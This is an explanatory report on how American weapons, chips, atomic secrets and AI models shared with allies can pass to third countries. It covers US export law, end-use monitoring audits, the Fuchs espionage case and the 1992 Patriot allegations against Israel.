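# When American technology shared with allies is passed on to third countries

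## What onward diversion is and what the rules forbid

The United States shares weapons, designs, computer chips and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI) models with friendly governments and with companies in their countries. Onward diversion is the movement of that technology from a friendly state to a third country that the original supplier did not approve. A government may choose to make the transfer, a company may make it secretly, or the friendly state may lose control of the technology. The worry goes back to the atomic bomb project of the 1940s, which the United States shared with Britain. It came up again in the 1990s and 2000s over Israeli arms sales to China, and in 2026 over a South Korean telecom company's access to one of the most capable AI models.

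The word "diversion" covers several quite different events, and the rules treat them differently. There are four main routes, each given here with an invented example:

- A government passes on US items. (Country A buys a hundred American missiles and ships ten of them to Country C.)
- A government sells its own product, which its engineers derived from US technology. (After twenty years of servicing American radars, Country A designs one itself and sells it to Country C with no American part inside.)
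- A company in a friendly state diverts goods. (A trading firm in Country A orders American servers for its own offices and forwards them to Country C.)
- A rival takes the technology from the ally by theft, capture or inspection. (Engineers from Country C tour an air base in Country A and measure an American jet.)

The missiles in these examples are US-origin technology, which means items or data made in the United States, or foreign items with enough US content that US law applies to them abroad. The radar is derived technology, which means an ally's own product, built with knowledge gained from US technology. It may contain no US parts. Several of the longest disputes are about which term applies, because American law gives the United States strong control over US-origin technology but weak control, and sometimes none, over derived technology.

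### What a buyer of American arms promises

The basic restrictions come from the Arms Export Control Act, a much-amended 1968 law. Section 3, codified as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, bars the US government from selling or leasing arms to a country unless the buyer first agrees not to pass the items, or the training that came with them, to anyone outside its own government without the President's consent. The buyer must also agree to protect the items about as well as the United States would. Passing supplied arms or technical data to another party is called retransfer.

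The President may approve a retransfer only if the United States would itself send the item to the new recipient. Washington has kept an embargo on arms sales to China since 1989, so a lawful retransfer of American weapons to China is close to impossible. Before a retransfer of the more significant items on the US Munitions List, the government's catalogue of military goods, the holder must demilitarize them or the new recipient must promise in writing not to pass them on. Congress can block the larger transfers by joint resolution, usually within 30 days, but within 15 for NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

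Companies selling abroad under a State Department licence handle much of the arms trade. The department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations put a similar bar on passing those exports to third countries, and they cover technical data (drawings, manuals, software) as well as hardware.

An ally normally needs American consent to pass on a weapon of its own that contains American parts. The act makes a narrow exception for government-supplied components. The ally can transfer the weapon without asking if the recipient is one of the close allies just listed, if the components are neither significant military equipment nor controlled missile technology and are not large enough to require notice to Congress, and if the ally tells Washington within 30 days. A separate treaty can also waive consent. In all other cases Washington can veto the transfer. The Carter administration used this veto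 in 1977 to stop Israel from selling Kfir fighters to Ecuador. Israel built the aircraft, but the engine was an American design.

### Reports to Congress and penalties

The act creates two duties to report when a recipient seems to have broken a promise, and people often confuse them. The President must tell Congress promptly if he receives information that a "substantial violation" may have occurred through misuse, unauthorized transfer or poor security. A violation can be substantial because of the quantity of arms involved or the gravity of the consequences. The President must also report immediately if he receives information that someone has transferred an item without the consent the law requires, whatever the size of the transfer. Presidents have delegated both duties to the Secretary of State.

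*U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, a March 2012 paper from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, notes that a report of a possible violation need not reach any conclusion. A penalty under this section requires a determination that a substantial violation took place, made either by the President in writing or by Congress in a joint resolution. Neither had made one between the overhaul of the law in 1976 and the date of the paper. Presidents preferred to suspend deliveries, which they can do without any finding. In June 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor with American aircraft, the Reagan administration held back four F-16 fighters and then twelve more planes, and released them all in August. That dispute, like the others the paper describes, was about how a country had used American arms, not whether it had passed them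 on.

The penalties are also oddly lighter for unauthorized transfers than for misuse. A country that commits a substantial violation through misuse can lose its credits, loan guarantees, cash purchases and pending deliveries. For an unauthorized transfer, the text in the U.S. Code takes away only the credits and guarantees. An ally that pays cash could therefore be proven to have made a substantial unauthorized transfer and still be eligible to buy under this provision, though the executive branch could suspend its deliveries on other grounds.

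*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes how the reporting works in practice for government-to-government sales. It is a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. As of February 2025, the Pentagon's tracker held 158 incidents that might have broken a transfer agreement, 53 of them still open. Since January 2019, the State Department had reported three violations to Congress and judged all three "nonsubstantial". Two of these were transfer violations in the same country, where a hostile armed group was driving American-supplied vehicles. For more than 150 other incidents, officials could not produce a record of deciding whether the law required a report. They told GAO that they usually consider reporting a violation only after confirming it, although the statute requires a report when a substantial one "may have occurred". The department's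 inspector general had complained about unreported transfers in a 1992 audit concerned with Israel.

In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American articles, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, and the case closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. GAO picked twelve incidents for closer study and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. I would not read the 158 as a count of diversions, because the tracker mixes combat losses, storage problems and modified equipment with suspected transfers.

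### Re-export rules for dual-use goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates computer chips, machine tools and most software under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. While the arms law works mainly through a promise by a government, the Commerce rules apply to the item itself and bind whoever has it, including a foreign company that has never dealt with the US government.

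A re-export is a shipment of an item covered by US export regulations from one foreign country to another. An American-made server in Country A stays under those regulations for as long as it exists. Whether its owner needs a licence to send it to Country C depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

A product made abroad can come under the rules in two ways. One is through its share of US content, under the de minimis rule. If a factory in Country A sells a machine for $1 million, and $300,000 of that is American parts that would themselves need a licence for China, the controlled US share is 30 percent. That is above the usual threshold of 25 percent, so the rules cover a sale of the whole machine to China. With $200,000 of such parts, this test would not cover the sale. The threshold is 10 percent for Iran and a few other destinations, and for some sensitive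 items any US content is enough. Arms rules have no such percentage, so a single American military component can bring the whole weapon under them.

The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant that relies on American equipment, even when the finished product contains no American parts. The US government has used this rule heavily for advanced chips because nearly every leading chip factory depends on some American tools.

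### Where the chain ends

An ally needs no American permission to sell a product that contains no US parts, uses no controlled US data and is not the direct product of controlled US technology. Washington can still object to the sale or threaten to withhold future technology, but it would be bargaining rather than enforcing a rule. If an American firm supplied drawings under licence, their restrictions also apply to what the ally makes from them. An engineer's general experience of American equipment carries no such restrictions, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a radar was built from that experience or from the drawings.

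That leaves the ally's own export law, which may be looser. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 acknowledges that US and partner controls still differ in places, and names chipmaking equipment as a particular concern.

The promises allies make about American technology also don't cover anything they steal. The Arms Export Control Act protects items "furnished" to a country under an agreement, and stolen items were not. Espionage laws apply to the thief, and the Commerce Department's rules in principle still apply to US-origin goods and data after a theft. But there is no licence, delivery record or listed serial number, so inspectors have little to check.

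If a rival steals American technology from an ally, the ally may not have broken the rules, which require it to protect the technology to roughly the American standard. If it met that standard and a skilled spy still stole a missile, that is different from having passed the missile on.

### How Washington checks

End-use monitoring is the set of US checks on whether supplied items are still where the recipient promised to keep them and are being used as promised. For arms, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors government-to-government sales and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors commercial ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*.

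Officials can carry out Blue Lantern checks before a licence is issued, before shipment or after delivery. In fiscal year 2025, they began checks on more than 390 export authorizations or requests in 82 countries, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 percent of them unfavorable. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* put the previous year's share at over a third.

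An unfavorable result is often less serious than it sounds. It means that officials could not verify the facts or found that they did not match the licence application, according to The National Law Review's account of the 2020 figures. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, while 20 involved an order or delivery that officials could not confirm. The rate also doesn't represent arms exports in general, because officials use a watch list of some 295,000 names to flag parties for possible checks, and in 2020 the checks reached only about 1 percent of licences.

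Golden Sentry has two levels of monitoring, routine and enhanced. Embassy staff must make at least one routine check each quarter. They fit these checks around other duties and might, for example, look over some helicopters while visiting a base. Enhanced monitoring, for sensitive items such as night-vision devices and shoulder-fired missiles, requires a yearly inventory by serial number and an inspection of the storage site. The Pentagon's own description, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, adds that buyers must agree to let American officials observe how they use the arms. Inspectors depend on the host for access, and several embassy offices told GAO that active conflict or limits set by the host had kept them away from storage sites.

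For dual-use items, the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment.

All these checks work better for objects than for knowledge. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can tell when a missile is missing. Pentagon staff must also report signs of tampering or reverse engineering, but an inventory can't reveal that someone has copied a drawing, because the original is still there.

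### The December 2025 audit on Israel

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel*, published on December 17, 2025, examined how well the Pentagon had carried out enhanced monitoring of the sensitive items it had provided to Israel. Its purpose was not to determine whether Israel had passed anything on.

The widely reported figure fell from 69 percent before the war that began in October 2023 to 44 percent in November 2024. Press accounts disagree on what it measures. Tanya Noury of Defense News described it as the share of items under enhanced monitoring for which the Pentagon "maintained records", and The Jerusalem Post described it similarly. The Dayton Daily News reported more precisely that 44 percent of the items available for inspection had up-to-date reviews and the other 56 percent were more than 30 days overdue. This second reading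 fits the yearly inspection rule better. If it is right, the auditors found late checks on most of the items, which is less alarming than having no record of them.

The causes were mostly mundane. The embassy office responsible was short of staff, the State Department had restricted travel, and Israeli forces had taken much of the equipment into the field. Neither US Central Command nor the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which oversee that office, had inspected its work. The auditors warned that adversaries in the region could acquire sensitive weapons if accountability stayed this weak. But The Jerusalem Post reports that they also cautioned that incomplete monitoring does not imply misuse by Israel. Nor is a missing record evidence that an item has gone to a third country, since it means only that Washington can't confirm where the item is.

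Ukraine is a useful comparison because few people suspect it of supplying Russia. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that 60 percent of the sensitive items there were overdue for inventory in June 2023. By May 2024 the figure was 12 percent, after Ukraine began to report on its own stocks and the embassy improved its procedures. The size of the backlog depended on how hard it was to count items during a war.

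A presidential order of February 2026 calls for reviewing enhanced monitoring and reforming the process for approving retransfers, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

### What an ally could hold of an AI model

Sharing an AI model can mean handing over a file or only letting someone use a service, and the two carry different risks of onward diversion.

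Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which takes months and costs a great deal of money. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer, or retrain it to remove safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the ally might never notice. Export rules for weights are unsettled. BIS has declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled the most advanced weights.

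Remote access is the use of a model or chips over a network without receiving the weights or hardware. An ally's ministry might send questions to a model that runs in an American data centre. It could pass on its login or let a third party send questions through its account, but the developer keeps the weights and can log the traffic, refuse requests or close the account. Similarly, a Chinese company can rent chips in a country friendly to the United States and run its own software on them without the hardware leaving that country.

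Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. Someone puts a very large number of questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the replies. The weaker model gains part of the strong one's ability, though usually not all of it. This requires only remote access to the strong model, not its weights, so answers collected through an ally's account could be used to train a rival's model even if no American file ever left the United States. The new model is close to derived technology in the sense used for the radar, since it has its own weights and none of them need be copied from the American model.

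## Atomic bomb secrets shared with Britain, 1943–1950

The earliest well-documented dispute over shared American technology reaching third countries was about knowledge rather than equipment. During the Second World War the United States let British scientists into the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb. One scientist working for Britain then told a French colleague about American research, and another gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb.

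### The Quebec Agreement

The technology was partly British from the start. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, would be enough for a bomb. According to *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War* (Turchetti, 2020), a British delegation told the Americans about this line of research that autumn without asking for anything in return. By 1942 the American effort was much larger than the British one, the US Army had taken it over, and Army officers were restricting what American scientists could tell the British.

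Churchill complained, but Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, rejected the complaint. Turchetti reports that Bush had a grievance of his own, because Britain had arranged to develop its atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys, with Canada and with scientists of the Free French, the movement that fought on after France surrendered. So the Americans were already uneasy about the French before the agreement that the French affair later strained.

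Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on August 19. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent. In the third clause, they agreed not to "communicate any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent". This clause was an early form of the consent requirement that buyers of American arms now face, but it also required Washington to get London's permission.

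The agreement provided for "full and effective interchange" in research, but left information about large plants to case-by-case arrangements. A Combined Policy Committee was to settle questions of interpretation. The agreement included no inspections or penalties and did not specify which official could give consent. It was also secret. Congress did not know of the agreement when it legislated on atomic energy in 1946, and the British government published it as a Command Paper only in 1954, according to UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), an entry in its treaty records.

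### Halban's visit to Joliot-Curie

The French had their own claim. In 1939 a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot-Curie patented methods for getting controlled energy from uranium. Hans von Halban's son told the Nuclear Museum in an interview that his father was one of four scientists named on the patents. The four scientists assigned their rights to the French state research centre. When France fell in June 1940, Halban escaped to England with the country's whole stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. He also had Joliot-Curie's verbal authority to get the best terms he could for France.

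Halban wanted France to have a place in the post-war nuclear world as the equal of the United States and Britain. Britain accepted his offer without telling Washington, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy blog. By the usual account, Britain took over the scientists' rights for most of the world in 1942 and promised France rights within French territory. Wellerstein treats this as a violation of the Quebec Agreement. That seems a little harsh, since Britain made the promise before it signed the agreement. But when Britain pledged in the agreement to keep third parties out, it did not disclose its existing promise to France.

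Paris was liberated in late August 1944, and in November Halban, who by then worked at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, visited Joliot-Curie in Paris. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of Tube Alloys, had approved the trip and persuaded the American ambassador in London to agree. Halban was supposed to give only the "barest outline" of the work. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, opposed the visit and did not accept that an ambassador who knew little about the bomb could give the consent the agreement required.

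Groves's agents questioned Halban on his return to London and concluded that he had disclosed much more than an outline, according to a passage of Groves's memoirs reproduced in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025). Groves described the disclosures as vital information that Americans had developed with American money, but conceded that they confirmed things Joliot-Curie might already have suspected. Confirmation is still useful, because a scientist who knows that a method has worked can stop spending money on the alternatives. This is Groves's account, and he had a low opinion of the whole arrangement. Halban maintained that he had discussed patents and given away no secrets. He lost his position in Montreal anyway, and the Americans would not let him leave North America for about a year.

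Groves cared so much because Joliot-Curie was a member of the French Communist Party. In February 1945 Joliot-Curie met Anderson and made it clear that France would have to turn to Russia if Britain and the United States never admitted it to full collaboration. In Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Robert S. Norris describes the fear that Joliot-Curie would tell Moscow whatever he learned. French scientists from the Montreal laboratory were also going home, against Groves's wishes, with what they had legitimately learned there. When France began its own atomic project in May 1945, the British assured Groves that one of these scientists, Pierre Auger, would correct the French only if they made serious errors. Groves trusted Auger's integrity but noted that his greatest loyalty was naturally to France.

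No reliable evidence shows that anything Halban said in Paris reached the Soviet Union. The known diversion was to France, an ally, and Groves complained mainly of the harm to American bargaining power. By then Moscow had a much better source inside Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb.

### How Fuchs got to Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Peierls recruited him for Tube Alloys in 1941. MI5, the British domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs but cleared him, and Peierls vouched for him, according to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study based on MI5's files. MI5 had had a report since 1934 that Fuchs was a communist, but it came from a German consul, and officials were reluctant to take the Nazi government's word about a refugee. They also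 needed physicists. Kassimeris and Price note that a significant number of scientists with similar politics got wartime clearances they would not have got in peacetime.

In late 1943 Fuchs sailed to New York with the British mission to the Manhattan Project. The British supply office in North America had assured Groves that British security had cleared every member, and Groves accepted this in place of an American investigation. The assurance was true, but British officials decided not to tell the Americans much about Fuchs's background. An MI5 officer, Major Garrett, had reasoned that Fuchs was "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to contact communists.

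A fuller report might have kept Fuchs out, but Groves was willing to take political risks for people he thought he needed. In 1943 he had overruled his own security officers to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, whose wife and brother had both been communists.

Fuchs's move to Los Alamos was partly a matter of chance. He spent his first months in New York, working on the theory of a plant to separate uranium-235. In the summer of 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, wrote a letter, published with a commentary by Cathcart, to try to keep him there. He wanted Hans Bethe, the chief theorist at Los Alamos, to say if asked that Fuchs would not be especially useful. Chadwick wanted to keep Fuchs because he knew about separation plants and Britain might want to build one, not because of security concerns. Fuchs was also reluctant to go, according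 to Cathcart, but he went in August.

### What Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his spying from 1942, as he did in his confession. Historians who have used Soviet records put his first meeting with a Soviet officer in August 1941. From his confession, his courier's testimony and Soviet documents, they have pieced together roughly this sequence:

- **Britain, 1941–1943.** He handed over calculations on gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by pushing uranium gas through very fine barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster.
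- **New York, 1944.** He described the American diffusion plant to Harry Gold, an American who carried material for Soviet intelligence.
- **Massachusetts, February 1945.** He gave Gold a report on the work at Los Alamos. It covered implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives on all sides until it can sustain a chain reaction.
- **Santa Fe, June 1945.** He supplied a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and the main dimensions, about six weeks before the first test.
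- **Santa Fe, September 1945.** He reported how much uranium-235 and plutonium the American plants were making, from which Moscow could estimate how many bombs the United States could build.
- **Britain, 1947–1949.** He passed on further material, including early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

The most damaging of these disclosures took place in the United States, where a man Britain had vouched for took the secret directly from an American laboratory. Britain did not pass on or lose a secret it was holding at home. American guards, censors and wiretaps failed to detect the disclosure.

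### How MI5 found him

After the war Fuchs went to Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, and became head of theoretical physics. Its security officer, Henry Arnold, raised concerns about him in late 1946, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. MI5 found nothing because, as Kassimeris and Price explain, he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In October 1947 British officials asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear him for a visit. The commission agreed in about two weeks, again relying on British assurances, and he was in New York by November 11.

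The decisive evidence came from American codebreakers, who learned from wartime Soviet cables that a member of the British mission, code-named REST and later CHARLES, had passed on documents in 1944. In 1949 MI5 narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, who was innocent, and tapped both men's telephones. It could not use the cables in court without revealing that the Americans had broken the code, so it needed a confession. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, confronted Fuchs in December. Fuchs denied everything at first, then a month later made a confession that MI5 calls "somewhat partial". On March 1, 1950, after a 90-minute trial, he received the maximum sentence of 14 years. The law treated his crime as passing secrets to a potential enemy, because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he handed over most of them.

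### How much time the Soviet programme gained

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Most serious estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to three years. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spying had advanced the programme by at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that without intelligence from the American project the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of two or three years. These figures cover all the spies, so Fuchs's share must be smaller, though probably not by much.

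Larger estimates of the time that leaked secrets saved the Soviet Union usually come from counting back from a bad forecast. In 1945 Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and James Conant expected three or four, according to a history of the project published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, notes that the 1949 test came almost four years earlier than American officials expected. That gap includes the officials' own forecasting error. Bush and Conant were about right without assuming that Moscow had the drawings.

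Historians who favour a low estimate point out that the Soviet programme was short of uranium. Its first production reactor started only in 1948, so on this view the bomb drawings arrived years before the country had the plutonium to use them. Soviet officials also distrusted the stolen work. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who later ran the programme, suspected the early reports were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Soviet scientists therefore rechecked much of the material, which used up some of the time it might have saved.

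The case for a higher estimate is that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one, so its designers could skip many experiments and mistakes. Soviet scientists also had their own lighter, more powerful design, which they tested in September 1951, about two years after the copy. That gap is probably the best available clue to the right estimate, although the success of the copy must have helped them with their own design.

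### The American spies

Americans in the project also spied for Moscow, which is an obvious objection to blaming the alliance. Of the four Soviet sources historians have identified at Los Alamos, only Fuchs came from the British mission. The others were Americans: Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he began spying; David Greenglass, a machinist; and Oscar Seborer, a technician whom historians identified only in 2019. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces tapped phones and opened letters but caught none of the Los Alamos spies.

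The American project also leaked elsewhere. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) describes Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist linked to a Soviet military intelligence officer in the United States. American officials knew about the two men but feared that arrests would publicize the project, and nobody stood trial.

This objection is right on the most important point, that Moscow would still have heard about implosion from Hall if the United States had shut Britain out in 1943. But Fuchs could still have mattered, because he was a senior theorist who could explain the physics, which Greenglass could not. Hall could explain some of it, but a suspicious reader in Moscow had more reason to believe Hall's report when Fuchs's matched it. The British mission at Los Alamos had only some two dozen scientists, in a laboratory of thousands, and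 one of them was a spy. One case is too few to support a rate, but it hardly suggests that British vetting was better than American.

Britain was also responsible for a leak from Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, gave Soviet military intelligence atomic information and small samples of uranium. A Soviet defector in Ottawa exposed him in September 1945. He confessed in February 1946 and was sentenced to ten years in prison in May.

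### Why the sharing stopped

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most atomic sharing. It is usually called the McMahon Act, after Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced the original bill in December 1945. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons and the materials for them, and set penalties up to death for passing such data on with intent to harm the United States. It also barred exchanges with any other country, including Britain, on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, about three years before MI5 identified Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy, so that discovery can't have prompted the law.

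In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation", but American officials began to hold back months before the law passed. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, is the fullest short account of what went wrong. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help to put such plants in a country so exposed in a future war. If "exposed" meant that an invader might capture the plants as well as bomb them, this was partly a worry about American technology reaching a third country. The officials also thought that the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register a new agreement publicly, which could upset the current talks on international control of atomic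 energy.

The British replied that cooperation was neither full nor effective. Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build plants. The argument was still unsettled on May 6, when Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, forwarded a Canadian letter about what the words meant.

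Arneson lists no leak among the causes. He apparently wrote for the 1953 Bermuda conference, when everyone concerned already knew about Fuchs, so the omission is some evidence that leaks were not a cause. It isn't conclusive, because he was explaining diplomacy rather than the mood of Congress. News of the Canadian spy ring broke in February 1946, while senators were rewriting McMahon's bill, and historians generally think it made the section on information stricter. Nunn May therefore probably had some influence on the law, but the secrecy of the Quebec Agreement may have mattered more. McMahon later told Churchill that if Congress had seen the agreement, there would have been no such act.

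Fuchs's exposure did more to prolong the cut-off. In January 1948 a limited arrangement had replaced the Quebec Agreement and allowed exchanges in nine areas, largely because Washington wanted the uranium ore piling up in Britain. In late 1949 the two governments were discussing something much closer to the wartime partnership. The talks had already met opposition in Congress, and they stalled after Fuchs's arrest in February 1950. Kassimeris and Price describe how Attlee's government then introduced positive vetting, a far more intrusive check on people in atomic work, to show the Americans that it took security seriously.

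Britain built its own bomb despite the cut-off. A cabinet committee approved the project in January 1947, and veterans of Los Alamos helped design the weapon, so it was clearly derived technology. Britain tested it in October 1952 and had a working hydrogen bomb by the end of 1957. By then the United States had much less left to protect from the British, and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had made it more eager to work with its allies. Congress amended the law, and on July 3, 1958, the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored exchanges on weapon design and is still in force. The agreement again forbids either country to pass the other's classified information to a third country without authorization.

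## The Patriot missile and Lavi fighter allegations against Israel

The best-known American allegations against Israel rest on thinner evidence than the case against Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs confessed, and Soviet records later filled in much of what he had left out. Israel had been receiving advanced American weapons and technical data since the early 1970s, and in the 1980s it sold large quantities of arms to China. By the early 1990s, some American officials believed it was also selling China American technology.

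Israel was accused of passing on technology from the Patriot, an American missile that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. Within about three weeks of the first press report, US inspectors had examined the missiles in Israel and found no evidence of a transfer. Israel was also accused of giving China technology from the Lavi, a fighter that Israel developed with American money and parts and cancelled in 1987. China's J-10 fighter looks much like the Lavi, but this allegation never received a comparable public investigation and is still disputed.

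### The Patriot leak of March 1992

The United States supplied Israel with two Patriot batteries during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israeli cities. Israel had to agree not to share the technology with other countries, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' daily chronology entry *Wednesday, March 11, 1992* (1992).

On March 12, 1992, the Washington Times reported that the Bush administration was investigating intelligence that Israel had secretly supplied China with a Patriot missile "or its technology". The distinction matters because an inventory would reveal a missing missile but not a transfer of technology. In *Off Target*, a critical review of the press coverage, Emerson (1992) reports that administration officials said the intelligence raised only the possibility that China had acquired Patriot technology from Israel. One of the story's two reporters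 told him that the intelligence had mentioned the missile itself and that several sources had confirmed this. The intelligence was secret, so readers could not check either version.

China had a plausible reason to want the information. Duncan Clarke's *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers* (1995) explained that knowing how the Patriot worked might have let China modify its M-9 and M-11 ballistic missiles to get past American defences. Israel's motive is harder to see, because China had military ties with Syria and Iran, and an improved Chinese missile might have ended up aimed at Israel. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *A Partial Clearing of the Air* (1992), cited those ties as a reason the charge's failure was unsurprising. However, Clarke mentions reports that China gave Israel information about the M-9 and M-11 in exchange, which Israel would certainly have wanted.

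### What the inspectors could check

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney raised the intelligence with Israel's defence minister, Moshe Arens, at the Pentagon on March 16. The State Department announced the same day that it would send a team of inspectors to Israel, and Israel let them in. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Arens Agrees to American Request for Investigation of Arms Charges* presents the visit as an American idea, while Emerson writes that Israel insisted on it.

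Sinclair Martel, a deputy assistant secretary of state, led the team, which included Pentagon staff and had 15 or 17 members, depending on the account. They looked for signs that someone had tampered with the Patriots. They also questioned Israeli officials about the resale of other American weapons and technology, according to *No Evidence Israel Transferred Patriot Technology* (Scherr, 1992), a US government news report.

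On April 2 the State Department announced that the team had found no evidence that Israel had transferred a Patriot or its technology. The department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, gave Israel "a clean bill of health on the Patriot issue", called the matter closed and praised Israel's cooperation. She said whoever had leaked the intelligence owed both governments an apology. JTA later wrote that the administration "was forced to apologize", but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Exonerates Israel on Patriot Sales to China* reported at the time that Tutwiler had said the administration owed Israel no apology.

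All the missiles were intact, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, April 2, 1992* (1992), which summarizes a Washington Post report. This ruled out the claim that Israel had given away a missile, but the inspectors had no way to tell whether anyone had given China photographs or other information. Tutwiler herself acknowledged that it is hard to prove a negative. The inspection therefore left the claim about technology unsupported but did not disprove it.

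Some officials never accepted the clearance. On April 8 the Washington Times reported another leak. According to the leak, two Chinese diplomats had told Americans that Israel did transfer Patriot technology. In January 1993 the departing CIA director, Robert Gates, said that China had obtained such technology but that US officials disagreed about whether Israel was the source. Clarke, citing unnamed officials, reports that Cheney had concluded that Israel was responsible, and that others believed it had passed on "technical documents". None of these people published their evidence. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also had Patriots by then, so even if Gates was right that China had the technology, it need not have come from Israel. The State Department's finding is still the only one based on an on-site investigation, and nothing made public since has overturned it.

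### The Funk audit

On April 1, the day before Tutwiler's announcement, the State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, released an audit with a much broader accusation. The audit did not deal with the Patriot, though people often conflate it with the Patriot allegation.

Funk's main question was whether the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, which licensed commercial arms exports, had made sure that buyers kept American military technology to themselves. According to Clarke, the audit began in 1990 because defence companies had complained about slow licences. The auditors then learned that the licensing office had ignored many memoranda in which the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate US agency, objected to licences for Israel. An analyst at the disarmament agency suggested that the auditors look into 12 allegations from intelligence reports.

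The 69-page public version named no country. In the passages that JTA quotes, it accused "a major recipient" of American arms and know-how of a "systematic and growing pattern of unauthorized transfers". Pro-Israel activists told JTA that classified sections, which went only to members of Congress, named Israel. The audit charged that the bureau had received information about such transfers as early as 1983 and had failed to tell Congress or other State Department officials.

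The audit also found that officials had hardly tried to check. Clarke writes that despite thousands of commercial sales to Israel, the licensing office had carried out only three or four end-use checks there, none of them on a major weapons system. In an April 1991 cable, the bureau told the embassy in the country concerned to investigate shipments in detail only when Washington authorized it, and otherwise to accept the local government's word. Funk told reporters that no other country got this treatment. The cable bore Secretary of State James Baker's name, as all the department's cables did, but Baker apparently knew nothing of the policy until Funk briefed him that summer. According to Funk, Baker rescinded the order at once.

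IRmep, a campaign group that won the release of a redacted annex in 2011, attributes a stronger statement to the audit. Its page *Report of Audit* carries the headline "[Israel] is systematically violating U.S. arms control laws." The group added the name "Israel" and left the auditors' qualification, "according to numerous intelligence reports", out of the headline, though the page quotes the full sentence further down.

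That qualification matters because the auditors had not themselves established that the transfers took place. The Los Angeles Times reported that Funk conceded he had no "smoking gun" and that his office had not tried to verify the intelligence. He relied on formal reports from the CIA and other agencies, whose senior people considered them reliable. According to a Washington Post account quoted by Emerson, the auditors "had never actually tracked any transfer of U.S. technology by Israel".

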